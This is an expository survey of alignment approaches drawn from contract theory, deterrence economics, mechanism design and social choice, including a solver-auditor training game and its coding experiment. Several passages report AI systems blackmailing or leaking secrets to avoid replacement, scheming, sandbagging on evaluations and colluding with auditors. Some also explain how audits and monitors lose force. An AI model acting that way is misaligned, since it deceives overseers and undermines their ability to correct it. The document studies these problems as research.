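Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main lesson from what lies outside a contract's terms. In an example they take from earlier research on AI accidents, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. When a vase of water later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function includes nothing about vases. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't cover it.

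She would do so because her contract includes more than its written terms. A court might make her pay for the vase, her employer might fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. The same institutions protect her from unreasonable demands, such as finishing the job after her employer has locked her out. People can sign incomplete contracts because they can roughly predict how others would fill the gaps.

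A robot that moves boxes would need more than a fixed rule against breaking vases. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody will care about the vase. If the patients believe that breaking this particular vase will anger the gods, breaking it may be wrong after all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that courts, customs and norms must fill the gaps in the rules for AI, as they do for people. They think it would be impossible to program in all of a community's norms, so they want systems that can predict which actions the people around them would condemn and count that condemnation against an action. This differs from learning what individuals prefer, because norms belong to groups.

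Progress has been uneven on the proposal's two parts, which are predicting what people would object to and giving that prediction enough weight. Language models have learned a lot about norms from their training text, so many can probably predict that people would object to a broken vase. Getting a system to give that prediction enough weight is harder when breaking the vase would earn it a higher score. A system that follows its community's norms will also share the community's faults, including any discrimination that most people there accept.

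### Language models and the contract (a, r)

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-authored, applies the theory to language models. It defines a contract as a pair (a, r). The action a is the model's way of responding, treated as a probability distribution over possible outputs. The reward function r(x, y) scores a response y to a prompt x. For example, it might give higher scores to responses without hate speech.

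In RLHF, developers estimate r from people's choices between pairs of responses. A common formula for the probability that someone prefers response 1 to response 0 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₀)), where r₁ and r₀ are the responses' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a 1-point lead for response 1 gives about 73 percent.

The contract is incomplete because the recorded choices cover only a tiny share of the situations a model will face. A model may learn that long answers score well even when they don't help. A rule against "harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harmful or as bias. Stanczak and colleagues look to social norms, welfare economics, and legal and political institutions to fill such gaps. Knowledge of local norms, for instance, would stop a model from recommending a bar in a place that prohibits alcohol. They also see the gaps as a chance for the people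 affected to help decide what a model should do.

Stanczak and colleagues deliberately leave out how to implement these ideas, and their definition leaves open whether the principal is a user, a developer or a company. They say a user proposes a contract by entering a prompt, which the model implicitly accepts or rejects. But the model received its rewards during training, usually before that user arrived. They describe rejection as a failure to converge on the desired output, which sounds more like unsuccessful training than a refusal. In ordinary contract theory, an employer has to offer enough to stop the worker from going elsewhere, but (a, r) includes no such requirement.

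### Aims formed in training

An employer deals with aims that a worker already has, whereas a model's aims, if it has any, form in training. LaCroix therefore revises the principal-agent framework for AI. In the revised framework, an AI system has no inherent values, and conflict arises because people cannot specify its objective completely and correctly. LaCroix asks separately whether the objective is right, whether people can check what the system does, and whose interests count.

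Predictive policing can fail on all three counts. A police force may want to reduce crime but train its system on arrest records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled. The system then sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Even with a better objective, residents might have no way to check the system's predictions or challenge its use. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs continuing governance as well as engineering.

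*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* defends the framework in its original form, arguing that models can acquire aims nobody gave them. It cites simulations in which models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. AI researchers call the covert pursuit of such aims scheming, and the paper matches it to two standard problems in economics. The first is adverse selection, in which one party hides what it is like before a deal, as the seller of a faulty car might. A model that behaves well only until its release is similar, and better screening before release would address this. The second is moral hazard, in which a party hides what it does after the deal, as an employee who shirks might. A model that secretly works against its user is similar, and better monitoring would address this.

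The paper says it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be, and suggests treating release to the public as the moment of agreement. This could reconcile the two views. Before release, a developer can still reshape a model's aims through training. A company that buys access to the finished model is in a position much closer to an employer's, because it has to take the behaviour that training produced and can only test, instruct and monitor the model.

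*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) aims to make the analogy more useful to engineers. It describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly conceptual, and formulates reward design as an optimisation problem in which the language model is the agent.

### The argument from agency rents

If the analogy holds, economics may also indicate how much people stand to lose by delegating to AI. Suppose a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. A find is worth either 500 or 2,000, and hard work raises the chance of the richer find from one third to two thirds but costs the miner the equivalent of 30. A bonus for a rich find has to be at least 90 to make hard work worthwhile, because hard work adds only one third to the chance of earning it. With a bonus of 90, the miner expects to earn 60, which is 30 more than the effort costs. Economists call this extra 30 an agency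 rent. The owner still benefits, because expected profit rises from 1,000 without the bonus to 1,440 with it.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson questions a prediction of catastrophe by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, some of them seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson takes this to mean that agency rents and failures will grow until people are far worse off. He finds no support for this in economics. Agents in standard models are already perfectly rational, yet their rents are typically modest. Hanson also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable advisers. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

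Christiano has replied that his scenario does not need unusually high rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary rents, build up wealth and influence, and later come into conflict with people. Agency models measure what an agent gains from a task, but not what it does with the gains.

The models also leave out some conditions that worry AI researchers. Most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. If the miner could reach the gold faster by digging under a village, and the owner has never thought of this, a model that includes only working and shirking cannot represent that danger. Economists have also rarely studied principals who are less rational than their agents, and they usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract. *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, another reply to Hanson, points out that advisers sometimes depose monarchs, a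 kind of failure that economists seldom include in their models. To assess Hanson's example, we would need to know whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones.

Hanson's argument is strong against the claim that intelligence alone makes an agent ruinous, but it is weak evidence about cases where the principal doesn't know what the agent can do or can't enforce the agreement. His critics have shown only that existing models can't rule out catastrophe in such cases.

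### Remedies designed for people

Principals usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that these will work as well on AI agents. AI agents do not want money by default, so a bonus gives them no motive. A developer could train an agent to care about its own funds, but this would create the kind of conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The threat of shutdown might deter an agent that valued its freedom, but would also give it a reason to resist shutdown.

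Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who profits at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motives, but a customer service system that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case may lack the ability to do better, and incentives would not fix that. Kolt acknowledges growing but limited evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, so motives may come to matter more.

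Economists have begun to model agents that misunderstand their situation. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and the agent disagree about how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose a task costs the agent 4 and has a 50 percent chance of success, which earns a bonus of 10. The bonus is worth 5 on average, but an agent who believes the chance is 30 percent values it at 3 and turns the task down. In the paper's method, the principal offers contracts that reveal which of several possible beliefs the agent holds, then uses this to choose the cheapest suitable contract. The method assumes that the principal knows the true probabilities, which is least likely when people delegate to an AI system because it knows more than they do.

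Human monitoring also becomes less practical as AI agents improve. If a person has to check every step, much of the benefit of delegating to a faster or more capable system disappears. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they may fail in the same ways.

Agency law also requires agents to interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, to ask for clarification in some cases, and to put the principal's interests first. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. But there is no simple way to translate a duty of loyalty into something developers can train, and Kolt writes that "this exercise in translation is the AI alignment problem". Even a perfectly loyal AI agent would be aligned only with its principal, which is called direct alignment. For example, an agent that runs an online shop might serve its owner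 by charging some customers unfair prices.

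## Can rewards, audits and penalties keep an AI system honest?

Agency law requires loyalty, but legal systems also rely on detecting and punishing misconduct. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) modelled deterrence by treating crime as an economic choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of other uses of the same time and resources. The expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the cost of the punishment to the offender, and U measures how much the person values each income.

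If a fraud earns 50, a 10 percent chance of a 600 fine costs the fraudster 60 on average, which deters anyone indifferent to risk. A 1 percent chance of a 6,000 fine deters that person equally well with fewer investigators. Becker looked for the policy that minimises society's total loss, which is the net harm from offences plus the costs of catching and punishing offenders. Fines cost society almost nothing, because someone else receives the money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the policy with the lowest total loss therefore combines huge fines with very few convictions. Becker saw two reasons to doubt this policy. Offenders seem to respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and judges or juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

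### The solver-auditor game

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts Becker's model to training language models. One model, the solver, answers a question. Another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a fuller check, such as a human review or a debate between AI systems. The developer then rewards or penalises both models according to the result. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and they do not assume that the solver thinks about getting caught.

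In the simplest version, each answer is either aligned or misaligned (for example, persuasive but wrong), and the check is always right. The game has six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Solver's reward if a check finds the answer aligned, or if there is no check | 1 |
| r_M | Solver's reward if a check finds the answer misaligned | −1 |
| Ω (omega) | Solver's extra gain from a misaligned answer | 0.5 |
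| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer | 1 |
| r_audit | Auditor's cost for each audit | 0.2 |
| r_fp | Auditor's further cost if the audited answer was aligned | 0.6 |

The extra gain Ω represents how strongly ordinary training favours misaligned answers. For instance, RLHF may reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance.

An aligned answer always earns the solver 1. If the auditor checks a quarter of all answers, a misaligned answer earns 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 + 0.5, which is also 1, so the solver gains nothing by changing its behaviour. If half the answers are aligned, an audit earns the auditor 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0, so the auditor gains nothing by changing either. The game is then in a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides vary their behaviour and neither can do better. In general:

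aligned share = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The share of aligned answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the audit rate depends only on the solver's. If the developer makes the penalty harsher by lowering r_M to −3, the audit rate falls to 12.5 percent and the aligned share stays at 50 percent. The harsher penalty makes the solver more careful at first, but audits then catch too little to be worthwhile, so the auditor checks less often until misaligned answers again earn the solver as much reward as aligned ones. The share of answers that are misaligned and escape checking rises from 37.5 percent to about 44 percent.

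Raising the auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer, r_catch, works better. If it rises to 7.4, audits are worthwhile even when only one answer in ten is misaligned, so the share of aligned answers rises to 90 percent while the audit rate stays at 25 percent.

### Do harsher penalties ever help?

Political scientists and economists have long argued about the same result in criminal justice. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, treated crime as a game between criminals and the police, and found that changing the penalty affects how the police behave but leaves crime unchanged. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, found the same in two further models. Spengler explains that Becker's result holds only if the chance of detection does not depend on what the police choose to do.

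Pradiptyo (2007) disputed the finding in *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilt the game using evidence from empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspections, as predicted, but also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. Rewarding the inspectors may not be reliable either. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, used another version of the game and found the opposite of what the formula above implies.

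The effect of a harsher penalty depends on whether the auditor is free to stop checking. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a principal, such as a benefits agency, that commits to its audit rates before people make their claims. They prove that a higher penalty can only help such a principal. In the example above, a developer could fix the audit rate at 30 percent, so that a misaligned answer would earn the solver 0.9 and an aligned one 1. With a harsher penalty of r_M = −3, a fixed rate of 15 percent would have the same effect, halving the cost of auditing without making the solver less reliable.

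Agarwal and colleagues propose a partial commitment of this kind, though they have not tested it. A judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest, so an auditor that flagged nothing could not hide the solver's errors. A smaller sample requires a more severe penalty, as in Becker's policy of rare convictions and huge fines. If the auditor flagged nothing and the judge reviewed 5 percent of answers, r_M would have to be below −9 to deter the solver.

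Even with a free auditor, training may never settle at the equilibrium. The developer would most like an aligned solver that nobody has to audit, but this doesn't last. Once the solver is reliable, auditing only reduces the auditor's reward, so training makes audits rarer. Without audits, training favours misaligned answers again, which makes audits worthwhile, and the cycle repeats. Because models change gradually, a developer who keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them close to the best outcome. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a program, called the controller, to adjust the rewards during training.

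### The coding experiment

The researchers tested this approach on programming problems. The solver and auditor both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The solver wrote a program for each problem or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test that it expected the program to fail, or abstained. The researchers used existing tests for each problem to check whether the program worked.

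The controller chose among eight sets of rewards, including one that paid the solver more for abstaining and one that punished missed bugs more heavily. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a set, trained the solver and then the auditor, and scored the pair on problems kept out of training. It used Thompson sampling, a method that favours options with good past results but keeps trying those it knows less about. The score measured what the developer wanted, and the rewards were only a means of getting it:

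| Outcome | Value to the developer |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no flag | 1.0 |
| Faulty program, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Faulty program, missed by the auditor | −1.0 |

At the start, 61.9 percent of the solver's responses to the held-out problems were faulty programs, which Agarwal and colleagues call hallucinations. Training with adaptive rewards cut this to 28.6 percent. The rate hardly changed in three comparison runs, ending at 62.2 percent when the solver trained alone, 60.8 percent when both models trained with all-or-nothing rewards, and 59.8 percent when they trained with one of the eight sets throughout. The reported 52 percent reduction compares 28.6 with 59.8. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, the rate was 56.75 percent with adaptive rewards and 84 percent with all-or-nothing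 rewards, a reduction of 32 percent.

The run that kept one of the eight sets of rewards failed as the game predicts. Those rewards did not penalize the auditor for abstaining when a program was faulty. As the solver improved, the auditor had less reason to check its work. Partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7 percent of the time, and most faulty programs passed unnoticed.

Most of the improvement with adaptive rewards seems to have come from abstaining. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed 58 percent of the held-out problems and 85 percent of those from LiveCodeBench, close to the hallucination rates before training. On the problems it would have skipped, its forced answers failed 86 percent of the time in the held-out set and 99 percent in LiveCodeBench, which shows that it had learned which problems to avoid. But on LiveCodeBench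 it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than the solver trained with all-or-nothing rewards, and it did worse than the original model when scored by the developer's table of values.

A system that solves almost nothing can still have a low hallucination rate. In another run, the researchers trained the solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It learned to abstain on 97.5 percent of its attempts at the held-out problems and solved only 1.5 percent, yet its hallucination rate was 1 percent, far below that of any other system. The main solver-only run, which gave no reward for abstaining, did not collapse in this way.

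Agarwal and colleagues ran each main method only once. The controller used each of the eight sets of rewards 8 to 11 times and ended with almost identical estimates of their value. Since all the comparison runs kept their rewards fixed, the experiment cannot show whether the controller chose well or whether any regular switching would have worked.

### Answers that are hard to check

Tests can establish whether a program works, but no such test exists for legal advice or a policy analysis. Agarwal and colleagues extend their model to a judge who makes mistakes. Suppose the judge condemns 80 percent of misaligned answers but also 20 percent of aligned ones. In an audit, a misaligned answer is then only 60 percentage points more likely to be penalized than an aligned one. The audit rate has to rise from 25 percent to about 42 percent to deter the solver. If the judge condemned both kinds of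 answer equally often, no number of audits would help.

*Alignment as Equilibrium Design* (Hazan, 2026) is an informal account of the approach by one of its inventors. A commenter replied that many alignment methods already work when developers have a reliable way to check answers. Without one, developers have to rely on good behaviour carrying over from cases people can check to cases they can't. The solver-auditor experiment offers no evidence on whether it does.

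An auditor may also work when it is weaker than the system it checks. A 3-billion-parameter auditor paired with the 7-billion-parameter solver still achieved a positive score of 0.17. In theory, a much weaker monitor could be enough. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers a strong AI system whose preferred action differs from the right one by some bias. For example, a system that orders stock might always want 3 units more than its owner needs, and its loss might be the square of the difference between the amount it orders and the amount it wants. A charge of 6 per unit ordered would cancel the bias, so a monitor that knew the bias could set the charge without knowing how much stock the owner needs.

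The monitor may be biased too. In their simplified setting, Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can restrict the monitor's choice of rewards so that even a biased monitor does best by picking rewards that lead the strong system to the right action. But the monitor still has to observe the strong system's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning.

Bergemann and colleagues also study systems that hide their abilities during evaluations, which AI researchers call sandbagging. A capable system can pretend to be weak, but a weak one cannot pass tests beyond its ability. If more capable systems are less biased, a developer can use evaluations to decide how much freedom to allow each one. If they are more biased, evaluations cannot separate the systems, and the developer can do no better than impose the same limits on all of them.

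Collusion is another danger. Hazan assumes that the solver and auditor do not collude, although both may be copies of one model. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. These pairs scored 0.165 on average, nearly as high as the 0.173 for pairs from the same stage. The results therefore did not depend on an understanding between two particular models, but the researchers do not claim to have ruled out collusion in general.

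Hazan considers the extra computation the method's main drawback. In the experiment, the increase was small. A run with two models and fixed rewards took about 22 hours of processor time, compared with 20 for the solver alone, but only half of the training steps in the two-model run went to the solver. Audits that require a human expert or a long debate between AI systems would cost much more than running a few software tests.

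### Institutions inside a system and payments between systems

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, objects to relying on an outside supervisor. Chai compares RLHF to a city without property rights, where the police have to settle every dispute, and proposes building the equivalent of property rights into the AI system itself. The system would have five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. If the exploration module makes up a fact that contradicts the knowledge module's records, the modules responsible get fewer resources in later rounds. Over time, modules should lose more resources by making things up than they would use to work out the truth.

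People would still decide which modules exist, set the initial strength of the links between them, and watch for warning signs, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources. Chai expects RLHF to remain necessary for cases the structure does not handle.

Chai's paper contains no proof or experiment. The proposal requires modules with separate parameters and budgets, so that a failure can be traced to the part of the system that caused it. Today's language models generally lack such modules. Even with them, the penalty applies only when a claim contradicts the stored records, so a false claim about something the records don't cover would go unpunished. Chai also warns that the modules might all settle for bland, noncommittal answers because these take few resources and cause no conflict. The solver that learned to abstain on nearly everything shows how easily a reward can lead to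 this.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) uses payments instead of penalties. A principal and an agent interact repeatedly while both are still learning. The principal pays the agent to avoid choices that harm the principal, much as a factory's neighbours could pay its owner to produce less.

The principal does not know at first how much to pay. In Helou's method, it tries different payments and narrows the range based on which ones the agent accepts. It then uses these estimates to steer the agent towards the choices with the highest combined benefit. Helou proves that the average gap between the combined benefit and its maximum shrinks to zero as the interactions continue. The proof assumes that the agent learns to respond almost optimally to the payments offered, and that the principal can test each situation often enough. The first assumption excludes an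 agent that keeps refusing good offers to drive up later payments.

Helou also simulated an agent that could travel fast and pollute heavily, travel slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that reduced pollution. Without payments, the agent usually travelled fast. A subsidy for the detour reduced pollution and raised the combined benefit. The simulation shows that payments can change what a learning agent does, but it did not test the method in the proof, because the subsidy was fixed and the principal did not have to discover it.

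### Who decides what counts as a good outcome?

Hazan argues that asking about human values first can obscure a more fundamental technical problem, and compares the solver-auditor game to a market that produces useful behaviour regardless of the participants' character. But the controller can't choose rewards until somebody fills in the table of values. Agarwal and colleagues describe the values in their table as one reasonable set of preferences.

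The numbers in the table determine how cautious the system should be. If no auditor is checking, an attempt is worth more than abstaining whenever the solver has more than a 55 percent chance of being right. If a missed error counted as −9 instead of −1, the threshold would rise to 91 percent. A student who wants a rough draft might prefer the lower threshold, and a hospital the higher one.

The other designs leave the same decision to someone else. Bergemann and colleagues take the human's goals as given, while Chai says that designers must choose a system's values on moral and political grounds. Helou's measure of welfare counts only the principal and the agent, so if the pollution fell on anyone else, the method would create no incentive to reduce it. The coding experiment's table also leaves out third parties. If Mark, whose recommender polarises its users, had asked the solver to write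 the recommender's code, a working program would have received the full score of 1.0.

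## How can an AI system weigh the interests of everyone it affects?

A developer who wanted to include outsiders in a table of values would have to combine their gains and losses with everyone else's. Welfare economists do this with a social welfare function, which gives each outcome a score. Korinek and Balwit expect the idea to appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a score. They also warn that a badly chosen function will do harm even if the person who imposes it means well.

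### Three ways to combine welfare

Suppose an AI system helps a city choose between two policies that affect three groups of equal size. The numbers show how well each group would fare.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 81 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 180 |

The utilitarian function adds the groups' welfare together and ranks policy A higher. The maximin function, which economists also call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off group's welfare and ranks B higher. The Nash function multiplies the groups' welfare together and also ranks B higher, because a product depends on proportional changes. Moving from A to B reduces the welfare of groups 1 and 2 by a third each but multiplies group 3's by five.

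These functions need different information about people. The sum needs every group's numbers to be in the same unit. If group 3's numbers should have been twice as large, the sum would favour B by 22 to 20, while the product would double for both policies and still favour B. But the product does depend on where zero is set, so it needs a meaningful zero. If group 3's numbers should have been 10 higher, the product would favour A by 891 to 540, and maximin would also switch to A because group 3 would no longer be the worst off. People's choices show which policy they prefer, but not whether one person's 5 equals another's.

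All three functions also judge a policy only by its results. Korinek and Balwit point out that this may omit other things society considers ethically important. For instance, if the city had promised group 3 a particular service, the promise would not appear in the table.

### When rankings conflict

Voting can work from people's rankings alone, which avoids comparing one person's welfare with another's. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majority votes can contradict one another. Suppose one voter ranks three options P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Whichever option an AI system chose, a majority would prefer a different one.

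The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. If there are at least three options, no rule that turns individual rankings into a social ranking can meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted rankings | The rule works however people rank the options | Majority voting that allows only rankings along one agreed scale, such as left to right |
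| Complete and consistent result | The rule ranks every pair of options, without cycles | Majority voting on each pair |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers P to Q, so does society | A fixed ranking that ignores what people want |
| Independence | Society's ranking of P and Q depends only on how people rank those two | Points for each place in a voter's ranking |
| No dictator | No one person's preferences always prevail | Following a single person |

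Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the welfare functions above because they use numbers for how much each group gains, not just rankings. But somebody has to supply and defend those numbers.

### Following only what people agree on

Korinek and Balwit accept Arrow's result but give up the demand for a complete ranking. People may agree that P is better than both Q and R even if they cannot agree how Q compares with R. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system socially aligned if its choices never contradict the incomplete ranking, or partial ordering, that society agrees on. To settle more cases, they would accept near-universal agreement. They expect nearly everyone to agree, for example, that it is good to save lives and bad to discriminate actively against minorities. Human rights similarly protect certain entitlements and leave many other choices open.

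In the city's case, the ordering would rule out a third policy that gave the groups 5, 5 and 1, because no group does better under it than under A or B. The ordering would not settle the choice between A and B, because two groups prefer A and one prefers B.

A standard of 90 percent agreement would leave many real decisions open. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analysed people's choices about which patient should get a kidney, who should receive donated food, which chatbot answer is better, and which of two groups to save in a trolley problem. It used each person's choices to estimate how that person would decide every case. By these estimates, the larger side had on average about 83 percent of participants in the kidney cases, 80 percent for chatbot answers, 76 percent for food and 70 percent in the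 trolley problems, though some individual cases were surely less divided.

A standard short of unanimity settles more cases but can bring back Condorcet's cycles. Suppose there are ten options in a ring and ten equal groups of people, and each group puts a different option first and then ranks the rest in order around the ring. Nine groups prefer each option to the next one, so the preferences form a cycle even though 90 percent of people agree on every step. A chatbot can produce far more than ten answers to most questions, so even a very high threshold below unanimity cannot guarantee a consistent ordering. A lower standard also lets a large majority take a small gain even when this greatly harms everyone else.

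Where the ordering does not settle a choice, people may still agree that the operator should be free to choose, as when a company designs a new product. In other cases, Korinek and Balwit expect any choice to be contentious and leave the conflict to governance. They also observe that larger groups usually agree on less. The ordering will therefore tend to settle the fewest choices for systems used worldwide.

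### What RLHF does with disagreement

Developers who use RLHF fit a single reward model to many people's choices, even when those people disagree. Suppose that, in a group of 100, 60 people would benefit 1 point more from answer X than from answer Y, and 40 would benefit 5 points more from Y. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, X wins 60 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even though X benefits its supporters by 60 points in total and Y would benefit its supporters by 200.

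*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for university. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford to study.

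Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. Because the Borda count averages over all the answers, a third answer can change which of the other two wins. Suppose X's supporters rank a new answer Z last, while Y's supporters rank it second:

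| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Now Y gets the highest score, although nobody has changed how they rank X against Y. This violates Arrow's independence condition. It also gives people a reason to lie, because if X's supporters pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40 percent and X would win again.

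Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count gives the same ranking as average welfare if people's disagreements are like random noise with the same pattern for every answer. But they also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. And they don't think strong preferences should always count for more, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

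Some researchers suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on a data set in which some people had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When they used the low end of the predicted range as the score, the figure fell to 13 percent. The model's accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

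The Borda result assumes that a reward model can give each answer any score. In practice, the model calculates scores from an answer's features, which limits the scores it can give. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the score is a weighted sum of these features, the standard training method fails basic conditions from voting theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains how it can violate even the unanimity condition. If two answers have almost the same features, the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may put those two in the wrong order, even though every voter agrees on which is better. A system trained this way could contradict even the partial ordering that Korinek and Balwit want it to follow. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a training method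 that reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

People sometimes choose the answer they like less, but they do so less often when they care more. In the example with two answers, the standard RLHF formula implies that X's supporters choose X 73 percent of the time and Y's supporters choose Y 99 percent of the time. X would then win only 44 percent of comparisons, so Y would get the higher score. If everyone's preferences were five times as strong, they would rarely make mistakes and X would win almost 60 percent again. Pooled comparisons therefore contain less information about the strength of people's preferences when people choose more reliably.

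In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this can reduce welfare. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average welfare any model could achieve to the average welfare the method achieves. Welfare runs from 0 to 1, and β (beta) measures how reliably people choose the answer worth more to them. When β is 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99 percent of the time.

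Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose a fifth of users get 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining users get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. When β is 5, the strong preferences of the minority and the weak preferences of the majority nearly cancel, so every answer wins about half its comparisons. The special answer gives average welfare of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but a developer who sees one comparison from each user cannot tell which answer is special. With many possible answers, the developer will almost certainly guess wrong, and users will get on average only 40% of the welfare they could have had.

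In general, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is also about 2.5 when β is 5. RLHF can do worse. If training can move the model to any answer, Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only that its distortion is no higher than the square of this number, or about 6.4. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one, and then RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, so it may misjudge answers that people seldom compared. If the trained model has to choose mainly among those answers, it may choose very badly.

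An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average. (It is named after Nash's work on games and does not use the Nash welfare function.) Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum.

These worst cases do not show how much welfare the users of real chatbots lose. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured the loss in a small experiment with people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and checked the results against other ratings. The best single mix of coffees would have given the worst-served group 1.28 times the welfare it got from Nash learning. Their method, which can serve different groups different coffees, reduced this ratio to 1.08. It guarantees that every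 group's loss is close to the unavoidable minimum, even when people belong to several groups.

Chatbots can adapt to each user in this way because they often know something about that person. That would help the students who need to hear about Pell Grants, but it would not help with a decision that many people have to share, such as which patient gets a kidney.

### Measuring a model by its impact

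For shared decisions, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each option by its features, such as how long a patient has waited, and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. If designers know each person's weights, they can summarise a model by its impact, a list of how far its decisions shift each feature compared with choosing at random.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. The first would gain 10 more years of life from it than the second, but the second has waited 4 years longer. Compared with tossing a coin, a model that always picks the first patient raises that patient's chance of getting the kidney by one half. On average, its choice therefore adds 5 years of life and recognises 2 fewer years of waiting. A participant who values both kinds of year equally gets 5 − 2 = 3 from this decision. A participant who gives a year of waiting three times the weight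 of a year of life gets 5 − 6 = −1. The total for the two participants is 2, so a utilitarian model would pick the first patient.

Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers in the impact, and so is total welfare, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The possible impacts form a solid shape with flat faces, and the utilitarian optimum is the corner furthest in the direction of people's average preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every impact inside the shape corresponds to one setting of the model's parameters (ignoring changes that do not affect its decisions). A designer can therefore choose the consequences first and then find the parameters that produce them.

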